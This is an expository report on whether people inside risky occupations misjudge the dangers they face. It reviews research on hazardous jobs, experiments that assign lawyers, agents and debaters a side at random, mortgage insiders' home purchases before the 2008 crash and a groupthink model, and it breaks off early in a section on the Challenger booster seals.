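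This kind of evidence shows that workers can tell more dangerous jobs from less dangerous ones, but not that they judge the size of the danger correctly. If everyone believed their job was half as dangerous as it was, loggers would still give higher estimates than dressmakers, and both would underestimate the danger in the way Akerlof and Dickens describe. The chemical workers' initial estimates are more informative because Viscusi could compare them with an actual accident rate.

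### Learning about the danger and leaving

In Viscusi's 1979 model, workers know little about the danger when they start, learn from what happens to them and their colleagues, and quit if the job turns out to be much worse than they expected. Their beliefs become more accurate with experience, unlike those of Akerlof and Dickens's workers, who start with accurate beliefs and lose them.

Viscusi and Moore (1991), in *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials*, set out a version with two periods. A new worker believes that the probability of getting through a period without injury is *p*. After a period without injury, the worker raises this to *p*⁺. After an injury, the worker lowers it to *p*⁻. So

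p⁺ > p > p⁻

The worker then compares the job with a safe one elsewhere. After a first period without injury, the worker always stays, because the job was already worth taking and now looks safer. After an injury, the worker may leave.

For example, suppose new workers estimate the annual risk of injury at 10%, but are only as confident as if they had watched ten people for a year and seen one injury. Their first year on the job adds an eleventh observation. A worker who gets through it unharmed lowers the estimate to 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and a worker who is injured raises it to 2 in 11, or 18.2%.

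Now suppose 100 such workers start together, the true risk is 10%, and everyone who has an injury quits. After a year, ten have left and ninety remain. The average estimate among all 100 is still 10%, but a survey at the plant would find 9.1%. After ten years, only about 35 would remain, and each would put the risk at 5%. They would be underestimating the danger by half, even if none of them had wanted to believe that the job was safe. Real workers also see their colleagues' injuries, which should keep their estimates closer to the truth, but this helps less with a disease that appears after people have retired.

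The model also implies that workers find poorly understood dangers easier to accept. If the new workers' 10% estimate rested on a hundred observations instead of ten, an injury would raise it only to 10.9%, so they would learn little from trying the job. When their estimate is less certain, they can learn more from the job and leave if it seems too dangerous. Viscusi and Moore conclude that, for the same average estimate of the danger, workers will accept lower wages when the danger is less precisely known. A new technology might therefore attract workers partly because nobody knows yet how dangerous it is, even if they are no more optimistic than anyone else. But this depends on workers being able to learn from an accident and leave, which they can't do if the first one kills them.

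To test the learning model, Viscusi and Moore used American survey data on 857 workers from 1981 to 1983 and records of workplace deaths. They used workers' decisions to quit to infer how workers weighed wages against danger and injury compensation. They expected experienced workers in risky industries to understand the danger better than new ones, and so to be more willing to give up wages for better injury benefits. The data confirmed this. If experience usually led people to deny the danger, experienced workers should have been less willing to make that trade.

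But Viscusi and Moore did not directly measure what these workers believed. They acknowledged that they could not tell from their data whether beliefs had changed or whether the actual danger or attitudes to risk had, and they assumed that danger and attitudes change slowly. Their prediction concerns experienced workers who are close to quitting, and people with bad experiences are overrepresented in that group. Experienced workers who are not thinking of leaving could be more complacent.

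Econlib reports survey results in which more than a third of the workers who quit manufacturing jobs did so after discovering that the hazards were greater than they had first believed. If people remember their reasons accurately, worried workers are leaving in large numbers. But someone who has left a job may exaggerate its dangers when explaining why.

*Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer* (Robinson, 1990) avoided this problem by measuring the hazard without asking the workers. Government engineers had visited 5,000 American workplaces in the early 1970s and recorded which chemicals people worked with. Robinson combined their records with toxicological data, mostly from animal studies, on 114 chemicals linked to cancer to calculate a risk index for 231 occupations. The occupations with the highest scores included chemists, biological scientists and laboratory technicians, as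 well as painters and hairdressers.

Robinson then matched the index to a survey of 1,837 young workers, 22.4% of whom said their jobs involved a high level of unhealthy conditions. An increase of four standard deviations in the index, almost the distance from the average occupation to the highest-scoring one, raised the probability of giving this answer by 26.4 percentage points and the probability of quitting over the next two years by 5.6 points. The survey took place in the late 1970s, before most American laws on workers' right to know about the chemicals they handle, so many workers had apparently noticed some of the danger without much official help.

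The evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on awareness. Robinson's result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only with a one-tailed test, which assumes that danger could not make people less likely to quit. Jobs with many carcinogens may also be dirty or smelly, and people may leave for those reasons. Robinson accounted for pay, job security and prospects for promotion, but not for unpleasantness.

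Workers who reported unhealthy conditions were 3.4 percentage points more likely to quit than similar workers who did not. That difference would change a workforce's average opinion only slowly. If 20% of the unworried workers and 23.4% of the worried ones quit every two years, and nobody replaced them, the share who report unhealthy conditions would fall from 22.4% to 21.7% after two years and to about 19% after ten. The typical estimate fell much more in the hypothetical workforce earlier in this report, when the most worried quarter left together. Attrition could have such a large effect only if quitting were much more closely tied to worry than it was in Robinson's data.

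Many worried workers also stayed and tried to change their conditions, so staying at the plant did not necessarily mean that a worker was content with its safety. Those who reported unhealthy conditions were 11.8 points more likely to say they would vote for a union.

### Hazards workers have lived with for years

The reaction to the TNT label shows that chemical workers take a new warning seriously, but Akerlof and Dickens's model predicts that too. In the model, people judge a danger accurately while they can still turn down the work, and adjust their beliefs only after accepting it. The workers who saw the label had not yet agreed to work with TNT. To find out whether they would later persuade themselves that it was safe, researchers would have to ask them again after a year or two of handling it, and also check whether they used the protective equipment.

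People may also react more strongly to an increase in danger than to the same danger once they are used to it. Viscusi describes a survey about an insecticide that caused 15 cases each of inhalation injury and skin poisoning per 10,000 bottles. Consumers would pay an average of $1.04 more per bottle to reduce each risk by 5 in 10,000. But when offered a discount on a version with each risk higher by just 1 in 10,000, 77% considered it too dangerous to buy at any price. The rest wanted an average discount of $2.86. Per unit of risk, they demanded almost 14 times as much to accept an increase as consumers would pay for a reduction. Some of the alarm about TNT may likewise have been a reaction to increased danger.

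Workers' judgment looks worse in studies of familiar hazards than in the label experiment. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes research in which construction workers overestimated the risks of tasks they rarely performed or did not fully understand, and underestimated the risks of routine ones. Railway workers who coupled and uncoupled train cars made similar errors. In a survey, 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms associated risk mostly with disasters and major accidents, and less with their everyday tasks.

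Seabury and colleagues attribute these errors to how people judge probability. Events that come easily to mind seem more likely, and a task done a thousand times without incident is not memorable. This explanation doesn't require workers to be afraid or to want to believe anything. An underestimate of a routine hazard is therefore weak evidence for Akerlof and Dickens's model, even though the model predicts it.

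Workers sometimes underestimate a danger because no one has warned them about it, rather than because they deny the warning. Viscusi doubts that the people who worked with asbestos in shipyards during the Second World War understood the full danger. Four decades later, chemical workers who read a label that called asbestos a cancer hazard nearly tripled their estimate of how dangerous their jobs were. This suggests that ignorance could explain much of the shipyard workers' apparent calm.

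Smokers have lived with a well-publicized danger for years and have a strong reason to play it down. In a 1991 survey of 206 people that Viscusi reports, smokers on average put the chance that smoking kills a smoker at 47%, and nonsmokers put it at 56%. Estimates based on scientific evidence ranged from 18% to 36%. Smokers saw less danger than nonsmokers, as Akerlof and Dickens would expect, but they still overestimated it, though by less than nonsmokers did.

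The gap between smokers' and nonsmokers' estimates of the risk also has more than one possible cause. Smokers may have lowered their estimates after they started, or people who already thought smoking less deadly may have been more likely to start and less likely to quit. Viscusi found that people who believed the risk of lung cancer was higher were less likely to smoke, which fits either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would need estimates made before people started smoking, or an experiment that randomly assigned some people a reason to play down the danger.

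## Experiments that assign people a side at random

Surveys of workers have the same problem as surveys of smokers. The job may have changed their beliefs about its dangers, or their beliefs may have led them to the job. Adjusting for age, training and income doesn't solve this, because researchers need to know what each person believed before joining, and usually nobody recorded it. Similarly, lawyers tend to predict outcomes that favor their own side, but Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that they have some choice about which side to work for.

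Random assignment removes people's choice of side. If a coin toss decides who represents which side, the two groups hold the same opinions beforehand, apart from chance differences, so a systematic difference afterwards must come from the assignment. If the groups have the same information but their average predictions differ, at least one group must be wrong. Researchers can therefore detect an error without knowing the right answer, though the comparison doesn't show which group is wrong or whether both are. The "insiders" in these experiments are mostly students and paid volunteers who have only just received a side to represent.

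### Two sides of a motorcycle accident

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer based their experiments on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Nobody else had seen the collision, and the driver had been drinking earlier that day but may not have been impaired. In a 1993 version, 160 students read the same case file, each randomly assigned the role of plaintiff or defendant. They predicted what a judge had awarded on the same materials and named a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and named a fair settlement $17,709 higher. The gap in predictions was nearly half the judge's actual award of $30,560.

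In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same four researchers varied when people learned their roles. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes by Autor (2006), describes the procedure. One group learned their roles before reading the 27-page file and predicting the award. The other group learned their roles after making their predictions, just before negotiating. Anyone whose prediction came within $5,000 of the award earned an extra dollar. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and both sides paid mounting legal fees until they did.

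The pairs who learned their roles after reading the file settled more often than the others, although they had the same money at stake. This result is more informative than their predictions, because people can't favor their own side before they know which one it is. Apparently a neutral first reading of the file still influenced them once they had a side.

That result is now less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles from the start, but the effect was much smaller. Their statistical analysis found it more likely than not that there was no effect, though they considered the replication successful overall. Their doubt is about how the timing of learning roles affects settlement. Other researchers have found the gap in predictions again with different materials.

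Spamann had 391 law students argue an insider trading case in a mock Supreme Court. Half of the students who represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who represented the defendant and 40% of those who played justices. In most of the classes, students made these predictions within 40 minutes of receiving their roles. Spamann points out that an average gap of 30 percentage points between the two sides is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias at all.

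### Valuing a company for a buyer or a seller

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients in reports that both clients saw, then wrote valuations that only the experimenters would read. The experimenters asked the agents to make these valuations as impartial as they could, and offered $3 for any that came within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance, who had valued the company at $14 million.

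The sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a difference of $7.8 million, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The agents are unlikely to have understated the value strategically, since their clients never saw these figures and an honest guess was the best way to earn the bonus. The three-dollar bonus may have been too small to make them think hard.

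The agents realized that their roles had influenced them, but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together these estimates account for only about $1 million of the gap between the two groups' valuations.

How the agents were paid made no clear difference. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some had the prospect of further business from the client. With only 56 agents across the three arrangements, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But the agents on a fixed fee also favored their clients, although they gained nothing by it. In another experiment, with 112 new volunteers, every agent received a fixed fee, and the two sides' private valuations still differed by $5.2 million. Moore and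 colleagues concluded that answering to a client influenced the agents more than money did.

They also tested 139 professional auditors and found a smaller effect. The auditors read five difficult accounting cases and decided whether each company's accounts met the official standards. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those who imagined working for an outside investor approved them 21% of the time. The auditors had reason to be on guard, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

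### Debaters who argue whichever side they draw

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions, where organizers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a topical motion. Competitive debaters know the assignment is random and are used to arguing for positions they don't hold. The researchers paid them for accurate answers to factual questions related to the motion.

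The debaters' factual beliefs moved toward the side they had drawn, and they became more confident in their position. These effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour in which each side heard the other's arguments, and even when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Experience of arguing both sides therefore doesn't seem to fully protect people from being swayed by the side they are assigned.

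### When unequal treatment of evidence is reasonable

Someone who dismisses unwelcome evidence may have had good reason to expect a different result. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raised this objection to many studies of political bias. In one common design, experimenters describe the same research to everyone but randomly vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. People usually rate the research lower when they dislike the conclusion, but that conclusion usually also contradicts what they already believed, which alone could lower the rating.

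Suppose two toxicologists read that an animal test has found a chemical to cause cancer. Both think that 80% of such tests are sound and always give the right answer, and that the other 20% are flawed and give a positive result half the time, whatever the chemical does. If *c* is the probability a toxicologist gave beforehand that the chemical causes cancer, the standard rule for updating probabilities gives

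P(test is sound, given a positive result) = 0.8c / (0.8c + 0.1)

A university toxicologist who started out 50% sure that the chemical causes cancer should now be 80% sure that the test was sound. An industrial toxicologist who started at 5% should be only 29% sure that it was sound, and so should think it was probably flawed. Neither has made a mistake or engaged in wishful thinking. The test should still raise the industrial toxicologist's estimate that the chemical causes cancer from 5% to 32%. The industrial toxicologists in the American survey could have been reasoning in this way.

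Experiments that assign sides at random avoid this objection. Random assignment can give someone a reason to prefer a conclusion without giving them any evidence for it. The volunteers who valued E-Settle had the same information and were equally likely to be assigned to the buyer or the seller. Debaters may well have had opinions about a topical motion, but random assignment spread those opinions evenly, on average, between the two sides.

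### How a role can change a belief

Random assignment shows that the role caused the difference in beliefs, but it doesn't show how. In Kunda's theory, the wish for a conclusion guides people's search for evidence, but they accept it only if they can justify it. Results from the motorcycle case fit this theory well. Students in the 1993 experiment remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other, and expected a judge to find their own arguments stronger. Hippel and Hoeppner likewise found that how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role early.

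The need to justify a belief would also explain why the bias was limited. A plaintiff might have liked to believe that the judge would award the full $100,000, but the file contained too much evidence against it. The experimenters chose an ambiguous case because they expected more bias where each side had plenty of arguments. This need may not always limit what people believe, though. In *Thoughts and Players*, a review of how economists think about beliefs, Molnar and Loewenstein write that people facing severe illness seem able to ignore virtually all evidence against what they want to believe.

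A rival explanation is that people can become biased without wanting their side to be right. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, asked people who had acted as prosecutors or defense counsel to predict the court's ruling after their role had ended. The participants remained biased even though they could earn a substantial reward for accuracy, which Stark and Milyavsky put at 100 euros. Engel and Glockner attribute this to coherence effects, in which people who are coming to favor one verdict reinterpret the evidence so that it fits together in support of it. People may keep this interpretation after they no longer have a reason to want that verdict.

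Other evidence does suggest a motive. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a post on the Imperfect Cognitions blog by researchers who also worked on the debating study, describes an experiment in which people bet on how well they had done on an intellectual test. Those who learned they could earn money by persuading others became more confident in their performance, although overconfidence could lose them money on the bet. Greater confidence also made people more persuasive. An executive who has to reassure investors or neighbors may therefore benefit from sincerely believing a plant is safe.

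Both explanations could be true. If the bias comes from a financial motive, paying an analyst a fixed fee should reduce it, but if it comes from having built a case for one side, the analyst may remain biased even with nothing to gain.

### What reduces the bias

The best-known remedy is to have people list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this on 98 business students, using the motorcycle lawsuit. Without the list, plaintiffs' predictions were $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle.

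Some students may also have adjusted their answers simply because, according to Stark and Milyavsky, they read in the instructions that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. But Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they considered too suggestive and tested the remedy on 468 law students. Listing weaknesses again reduced the bias in students' predictions, but not in what they thought was a fair settlement. Likewise, an engineer who lists the ways a dam could fail might estimate a higher risk but still consider it acceptable.

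The remedy also failed when researchers tried it with practicing lawyers on their actual cases. The researchers suggested that people more deeply invested in an outcome may be harder to correct. If so, the remedy may work least well in the situations that most resemble a career.

Asking students to be neutral did little. Spamann reminded some of them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Few students saw the reminder, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

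Spamann also cites a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer in which people estimated separate probabilities and then saw the overall probability calculated from them. This eliminated the bias, though the participants weren't lawyers and the questions weren't legal. The method could suit risk assessment, because engineers often estimate the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts will fail.

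Forming a view before learning one's role may help too, but it is often impossible. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real accident know at once whether they were the victim. An outside analyst could estimate a plant's risk before finding out who commissioned the estimate. The plant's own staff can't do that, but people considering a job there could write down an estimate before they apply.

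### From an hour in a role to a career

Participants in these experiments spent minutes or hours in their roles and usually had a few dollars at stake. People who have spent years in a hazardous industry and depend on it for their income could be more biased. But they could also lose much more by being wrong, as could mortgage bankers who bought houses of their own before the 2008 crash.

The bias seems to develop quickly. Some of Spamann's students received their roles five days in advance, and their gap was 29 percentage points, about the same as for students who had less than an hour. Spamann did not randomly assign the amount of time, so other differences between the classes could have hidden an effect of extra time. A bias that appears this quickly could affect new recruits in their first week.

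Evidence from professionals suggests that training and experience don't remove the bias. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions, describes research in which psychological experts assessed how dangerous criminal defendants were. Given the same facts, experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defense had. Their task resembles the judgments of engineers and regulators more closely than guessing a damages award does, because they were estimating risk as professionals.

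Results from real disputes are harder to interpret. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of 2,000 California civil trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement offer better than the result they got in court. More experienced lawyers made this mistake as often as less experienced ones. But cases usually go to trial because at least one side expects to do better there than by settling, so many of the lawyers who judged their cases correctly would have settled and never entered the sample.

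Workplaces also offer opportunities for bias that these experiments removed. Everyone in the motorcycle experiment read the same file, whereas a manager can decide not to commission a study that might reveal a danger. Bénabou and Tirole call this strategic ignorance, citing people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free and accurate test. The mock litigants also had to negotiate with someone who disagreed with them. In a company, most colleagues are on the same side, and Bénabou and Tirole argue that people who share a distorted belief can reinforce it in each other. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, add that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

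Roles can also make people too pessimistic. The buyers' agents undervalued E-Settle by more than the sellers' agents overvalued it. By the same reasoning, a safety inspector or an environmental campaigner, whose role is to find hazards, might overestimate them. An insider's low estimate and a campaigner's high one could both be biased, so the gap between them doesn't measure the insider's error.

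The sellers' agents valued E-Settle about 1.8 times as highly as the buyers' agents did. This difference is much smaller than the nearly eightfold one that selection and attrition produced in the invented workforce at the start of this report. But the value of a company with published accounts is easier to estimate than the probability of an unprecedented disaster. If the need to justify a belief is what limits the bias, being assigned a role could shift estimates of that probability by much more than a factor of two.

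## Mortgage bankers' own houses before the 2008 crash

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% over the next five years. Banks had contributed to the boom through securitization, bundling thousands of mortgages and selling investors claims on the payments. When many borrowers defaulted, these investments lost much of their value, and a global financial crisis followed.

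Many outsiders suspected afterwards that people in the business had seen the crash coming. The official American inquiry reported in 2011 that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" in the years before the crash. If insiders did see it coming, the industry was deliberately understating the danger when it offered reassurances. But the people who gave those reassurances may have believed them. The insiders in this section are mid-level staff who created, sold or invested in mortgage securities. Unlike chemical workers, they mostly risked other people's money, but they also bought homes with their own.

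### Homes as evidence of belief

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses mortgage bankers' own homes to infer what they believed about the housing market. A home is usually a large part of its owner's wealth, so the owner has a strong reason to judge the market correctly, and pay incentives at work don't reward a bad purchase. Shares in one's own company are a worse guide to beliefs, because employees may keep them out of loyalty.

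Cheng and colleagues drew their names from the 1,760 people registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They searched public property records for 613 of them and ended up with a sample of 400, mostly vice presidents, senior vice presidents and managing directors. They deliberately took more names from firms at the center of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide.

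They compared these insiders with 400 equity analysts, who study the shares of large companies, excluding those who covered homebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably had similar attitudes to risk, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. A second comparison group represented the wealthy public. It consisted of 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate, matched to the insiders by age and location.

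People who expected a crash might have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, so Cheng and colleagues first checked whether the insiders sold more than the others. But someone who recognizes a bubble may still not sell, because moving is expensive and they may not know when the bubble will burst. Cheng and colleagues therefore also checked whether the insiders avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. They excluded first-home purchases because people often buy a first home when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they think of the market.

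### What the insiders bought and sold

The insiders did not sell early or hold back from buying. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in each year of the boom. "Sold" means that the owner sold a home and did not buy a replacement within six months.

| | Securitization staff | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
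| Sold a home, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The differences in sales are small and mostly indistinguishable from chance, but the differences in purchases are clearer. In 2005, the insiders made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, after adjustment for age and for whether people already owned several homes. In supplementary tables that combine 2004 and 2005, Cheng and colleagues report statistically significant gaps of 5.2 per 100 a year with the analysts and 3.6 with the lawyers.

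The insiders sold their homes at a somewhat higher rate than the others in 2007 and 2008, but most of the difference came from people who had lost their jobs. Among those who kept their jobs, insiders and analysts sold at about the same rate, so the difference is weak evidence of good timing.

Cheng and colleagues compared each person's return from 2000 to 2010 with what the person would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in early 2000 without trading. Trading lowered the insiders' returns by 3.8 percentage points and the analysts' and lawyers' returns by about 2 points each. After adjustment for age, the insiders did 2.7 points worse than the analysts, a statistically significant difference, and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, which was not significant. These figures look small because the calculation assumes everyone had enough cash to pay for all their later purchases without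 borrowing. With half as much cash, the gap between insiders and analysts doubles to 5.5 points.

The 161 insiders who worked for issuers, which sold the securities, did about 6 points worse with their own homes than the 239 who worked for investors. Insiders at firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than those at firms that came through it well. The sellers should have been the most likely to know that the securities were worse than their ratings suggested, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that they used such knowledge to protect themselves.

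### Bonuses, hedges and subprime loans

The insiders also had more money to spend. According to their mortgage applications, those who bought homes during the boom earned on average $92,000, or 37%, more than those who bought in 2000 to 2003. The difference was 16% for analysts and close to zero for lawyers. A trader with a large bonus might buy a beach house for pleasure even while expecting its price to fall.

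But an insider who expected a crash should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and so should have bought a home that was modest for their current income. Cheng and colleagues found no sign of this. The average price of the insiders' purchases rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, about the same increase as among the analysts. The income data are noisy because they cover only people who took out a mortgage and probably omit some kinds of pay. The insiders were also quicker to resell homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that many had counted on income that didn't last. The second homes they bought in 2004 and 2005 were more often condominiums than the analysts' were, although no farther away, so some may have been bought to rent out.

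Cheng and colleagues had no data on people's other finances, so an insider who bought a house might also have bet against homebuilders' shares to make money in a crash. They thought such hedging was unlikely to explain the results, because bets against housing were costly and gave poor protection. Insiders could also have shifted risk to their lenders by making smaller down payments, but the typical buyer in each of the three groups borrowed about 80% of the price.

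The most important limit of this evidence is that it doesn't show what the insiders thought of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, because the insiders were not subprime borrowers themselves. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who helped to create mortgage securities derided them as garbage. A trader could believe that many of the loans were bad and still think that house prices would never fall across the country at once. In a column for the policy site VoxEU, Cheng, Raina and Xiong write that if Wall Street was complicit in lax lending, their evidence suggests that it did not expect a wider crash to result. So the insiders may have misled investors about the quality of particular loans, but on average they seem to have believed that the housing market was safe.

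### Whether optimists had chosen the trade

The insiders might have been optimistic about housing before they went into mortgages. Employers may have encouraged this sorting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some firms prefer over-optimistic staff because they cost less to motivate. Someone sure that the firm's mortgages will do well will accept a bonus that depends on them more readily than a doubter would.

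In 2000 and 2001 the insiders bought second and larger homes at about the same rate as the analysts and lawyers. By 2002 they were buying 6.5 more per 100 homeowners than the analysts and 4.7 more than the lawyers, after the same adjustments. The lack of an earlier gap suggests that they had not always been unusually keen on housing. However, the study doesn't establish when each person entered the trade, and some of those at the 2006 conference may have joined during the boom because it appealed to them.

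Sorting between employers does not explain the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues also compared 78 insiders with 136 analysts at the same 19 firms. The insiders again bought more in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, though not clearly more in 2004–2005. But optimists could have sorted themselves between departments of the same bank.

Attrition could also skew the sample, because anyone who foresaw the crash and left the industry in 2005 would be missing from a conference list drawn up in 2006. A few others could have stayed and sold their homes without noticeably changing the averages.

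The insiders may also have assumed that prices would keep rising, as many other people did. In two surveys that Bénabou and Tirole describe, taken during the housing booms of 1988 and 2003, about 90% of homeowners expected prices in their city to rise over the next several years. On average they expected their own homes to gain 9 to 15% a year for a decade, enough to more than double the value at the low end and quadruple it at the high end. If the insiders thought the same way, they should have bought most eagerly where prices were rising fastest. Their purchases in 2004 and 2005 fit that pattern. They outbought the analysts by about 22 purchases per 100 homeowners in Southern California, where the boom was extreme, and by 5.5 around New York, where it was milder, though the California comparison rests on only 52 people.

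### How denial can spread between colleagues

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) offers another explanation, in which people who work together persuade themselves not to believe bad news. As in Akerlof and Dickens's model of hazardous jobs, fear is unpleasant, and people can avoid it by ignoring a warning. In Bénabou's model, each person's future also depends on what their colleagues do. If colleagues who ignore the warning make the outcome worse for everyone, the truth becomes more painful to face, so more people ignore the warning.

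In a simple example, two bankers share the results of a fund, and each can buy one more batch of mortgages. The work of buying a batch costs the buyer $5,000. In a healthy market, each batch earns each banker $10,000, whoever bought it. In a failing market, it loses each of them $10,000. While they wait for the result, they feel 70% of whatever gain or loss they expect, so expecting to gain $20,000 is worth $14,000 to a banker, and expecting to lose $10,000 costs $7,000.

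Both have just seen reports that the market is failing. A banker who accepts the reports buys nothing. A banker who dismisses them buys a batch, assumes that the colleague is buying too, and happily expects to gain 20. The first banker's total, counting both money and feelings, depends on what the second one does:

| | Second banker accepts the news | Second banker denies it |
|---|---|---|
| First banker accepts the news | 0 | −17 |
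| First banker denies it | −1 | −11 |

If the second banker accepts the news, denial gives the first one 14 in hope but subtracts 5 for work and 10 for losses. The total is −1, so accepting the news is slightly better. If the second banker denies the news and buys, the first loses 10 either way. Accepting the news adds 7 of dread about that loss, for a total of −17. Denial replaces the dread with 14 of hope but subtracts another 15 for work and losses, for a total of −11, so the first banker is better off in denial.

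The same reasoning applies to the second banker, so two identical pairs with the same information could end up thinking in opposite ways. If both bankers accept the news, neither has a reason to change. If both deny it, neither wants to be the only one facing the truth, even though each would be 11 better off if they faced it together. In the main version of Bénabou's model, people know they tend to ignore bad news and so don't fully trust their own optimism. If the bankers in denial were only 90% sure the market was healthy, each would get −13.8, which is still better than −17.

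A warning that arrives after both have bought is even less welcome, because it can't prevent the loss of 20 that each now faces and would turn 14 of hope into an equal amount of dread. Bénabou argues that organizations should set up protections for dissenters in advance, because once people have committed themselves, they may all prefer not to listen.

Denial does not spread this way when a colleague's optimism is helpful. If a bank makes ordinary mortgages that stay profitable in a mild recession, a colleague who ignores gloomy forecasts and keeps lending makes the recession less painful for everyone, which makes the forecasts easier to accept. The model predicts contagious denial mainly in ventures that usually pay well but occasionally end in disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. It also predicts that denial will spread down a hierarchy more than up it, because a trader can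 lose their job over a manager's bad bet, while a single trader's mistake usually does the manager less harm.

### Telling denial from ignorance

The insiders' purchases help rule out one alternative to Bénabou's model, that worried staff kept quiet to please their bosses. Bénabou points out that people who only pretend to agree should reveal their doubts in private actions that nobody monitors, but on average the mortgage insiders didn't. However, the purchases can't separate denial from ignorance, because a banker in denial might buy the same house as one who has no idea that a crash is coming.

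Denial does not explain the early start of the buying spree well. In the model, denial requires bad news, and there was probably little bad news about house prices in 2002. Optimism or rising incomes seem more likely to explain that year's purchases, even if denial explains later ones.

Bénabou cites a 2012 study by Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, which found that analysts at the banks understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell. However, they gave a large fall a very low probability, even after prices had begun to drop nationwide. Their slow reaction looks like denial, but it could also have been honest reasoning from a confident starting point, as could the industrial toxicologists' doubts about unwelcome animal tests.

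Unequal reactions to good and bad news are better evidence of denial, because people who merely lack information should learn from both. Bénabou describes a 2010 study by Choi and Lou, who measured mutual fund managers' confidence by how far they departed from a market index. Managers traded more boldly after a year of beating the market but did not become more cautious after a bad year. Avoiding information is another sign, since someone who is merely ignorant has no reason to refuse free information. In experiments on intelligence and attractiveness, some people paid not to learn their exact rank. Bénabou and Tirole add that people in denial tend to get angry when someone challenges the belief, while people who are merely mistaken should welcome the correction.

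If insiders were in denial, their beliefs should also have depended on what they had at stake, as people's beliefs did in the experiments that assigned sides at random. The poor results of insiders at the worst-hit firms fit this prediction, since they probably had the most to lose. But those firms may also have hired the most optimistic staff or given them the worst information. A stronger test would compare employees who received the same warning about house prices at the same time but whose pay depended on mortgages to different degrees. If they were only ignorant, they should have changed their estimates by similar amounts, whereas denial should have led those with the most at stake to change theirs least, especially where their managers had also dismissed the warning.

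## The space shuttle Challenger and the damaged seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been finding damage to the seals in these joints since 1981, and the night before the launch some of them argued that it would be too cold to fly the next morning.

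The insiders in this section are the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built them. Unlike the mortgage bankers, they left dated memos, test results and minutes that show how they judged a single danger over more than eight years. Much of this record is in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in 1986.

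### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of one fitted into a U-shaped channel in the other. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed the gap, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, rising pressure would push the first ring into the gap and seal it. The second ring was a backup. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring.

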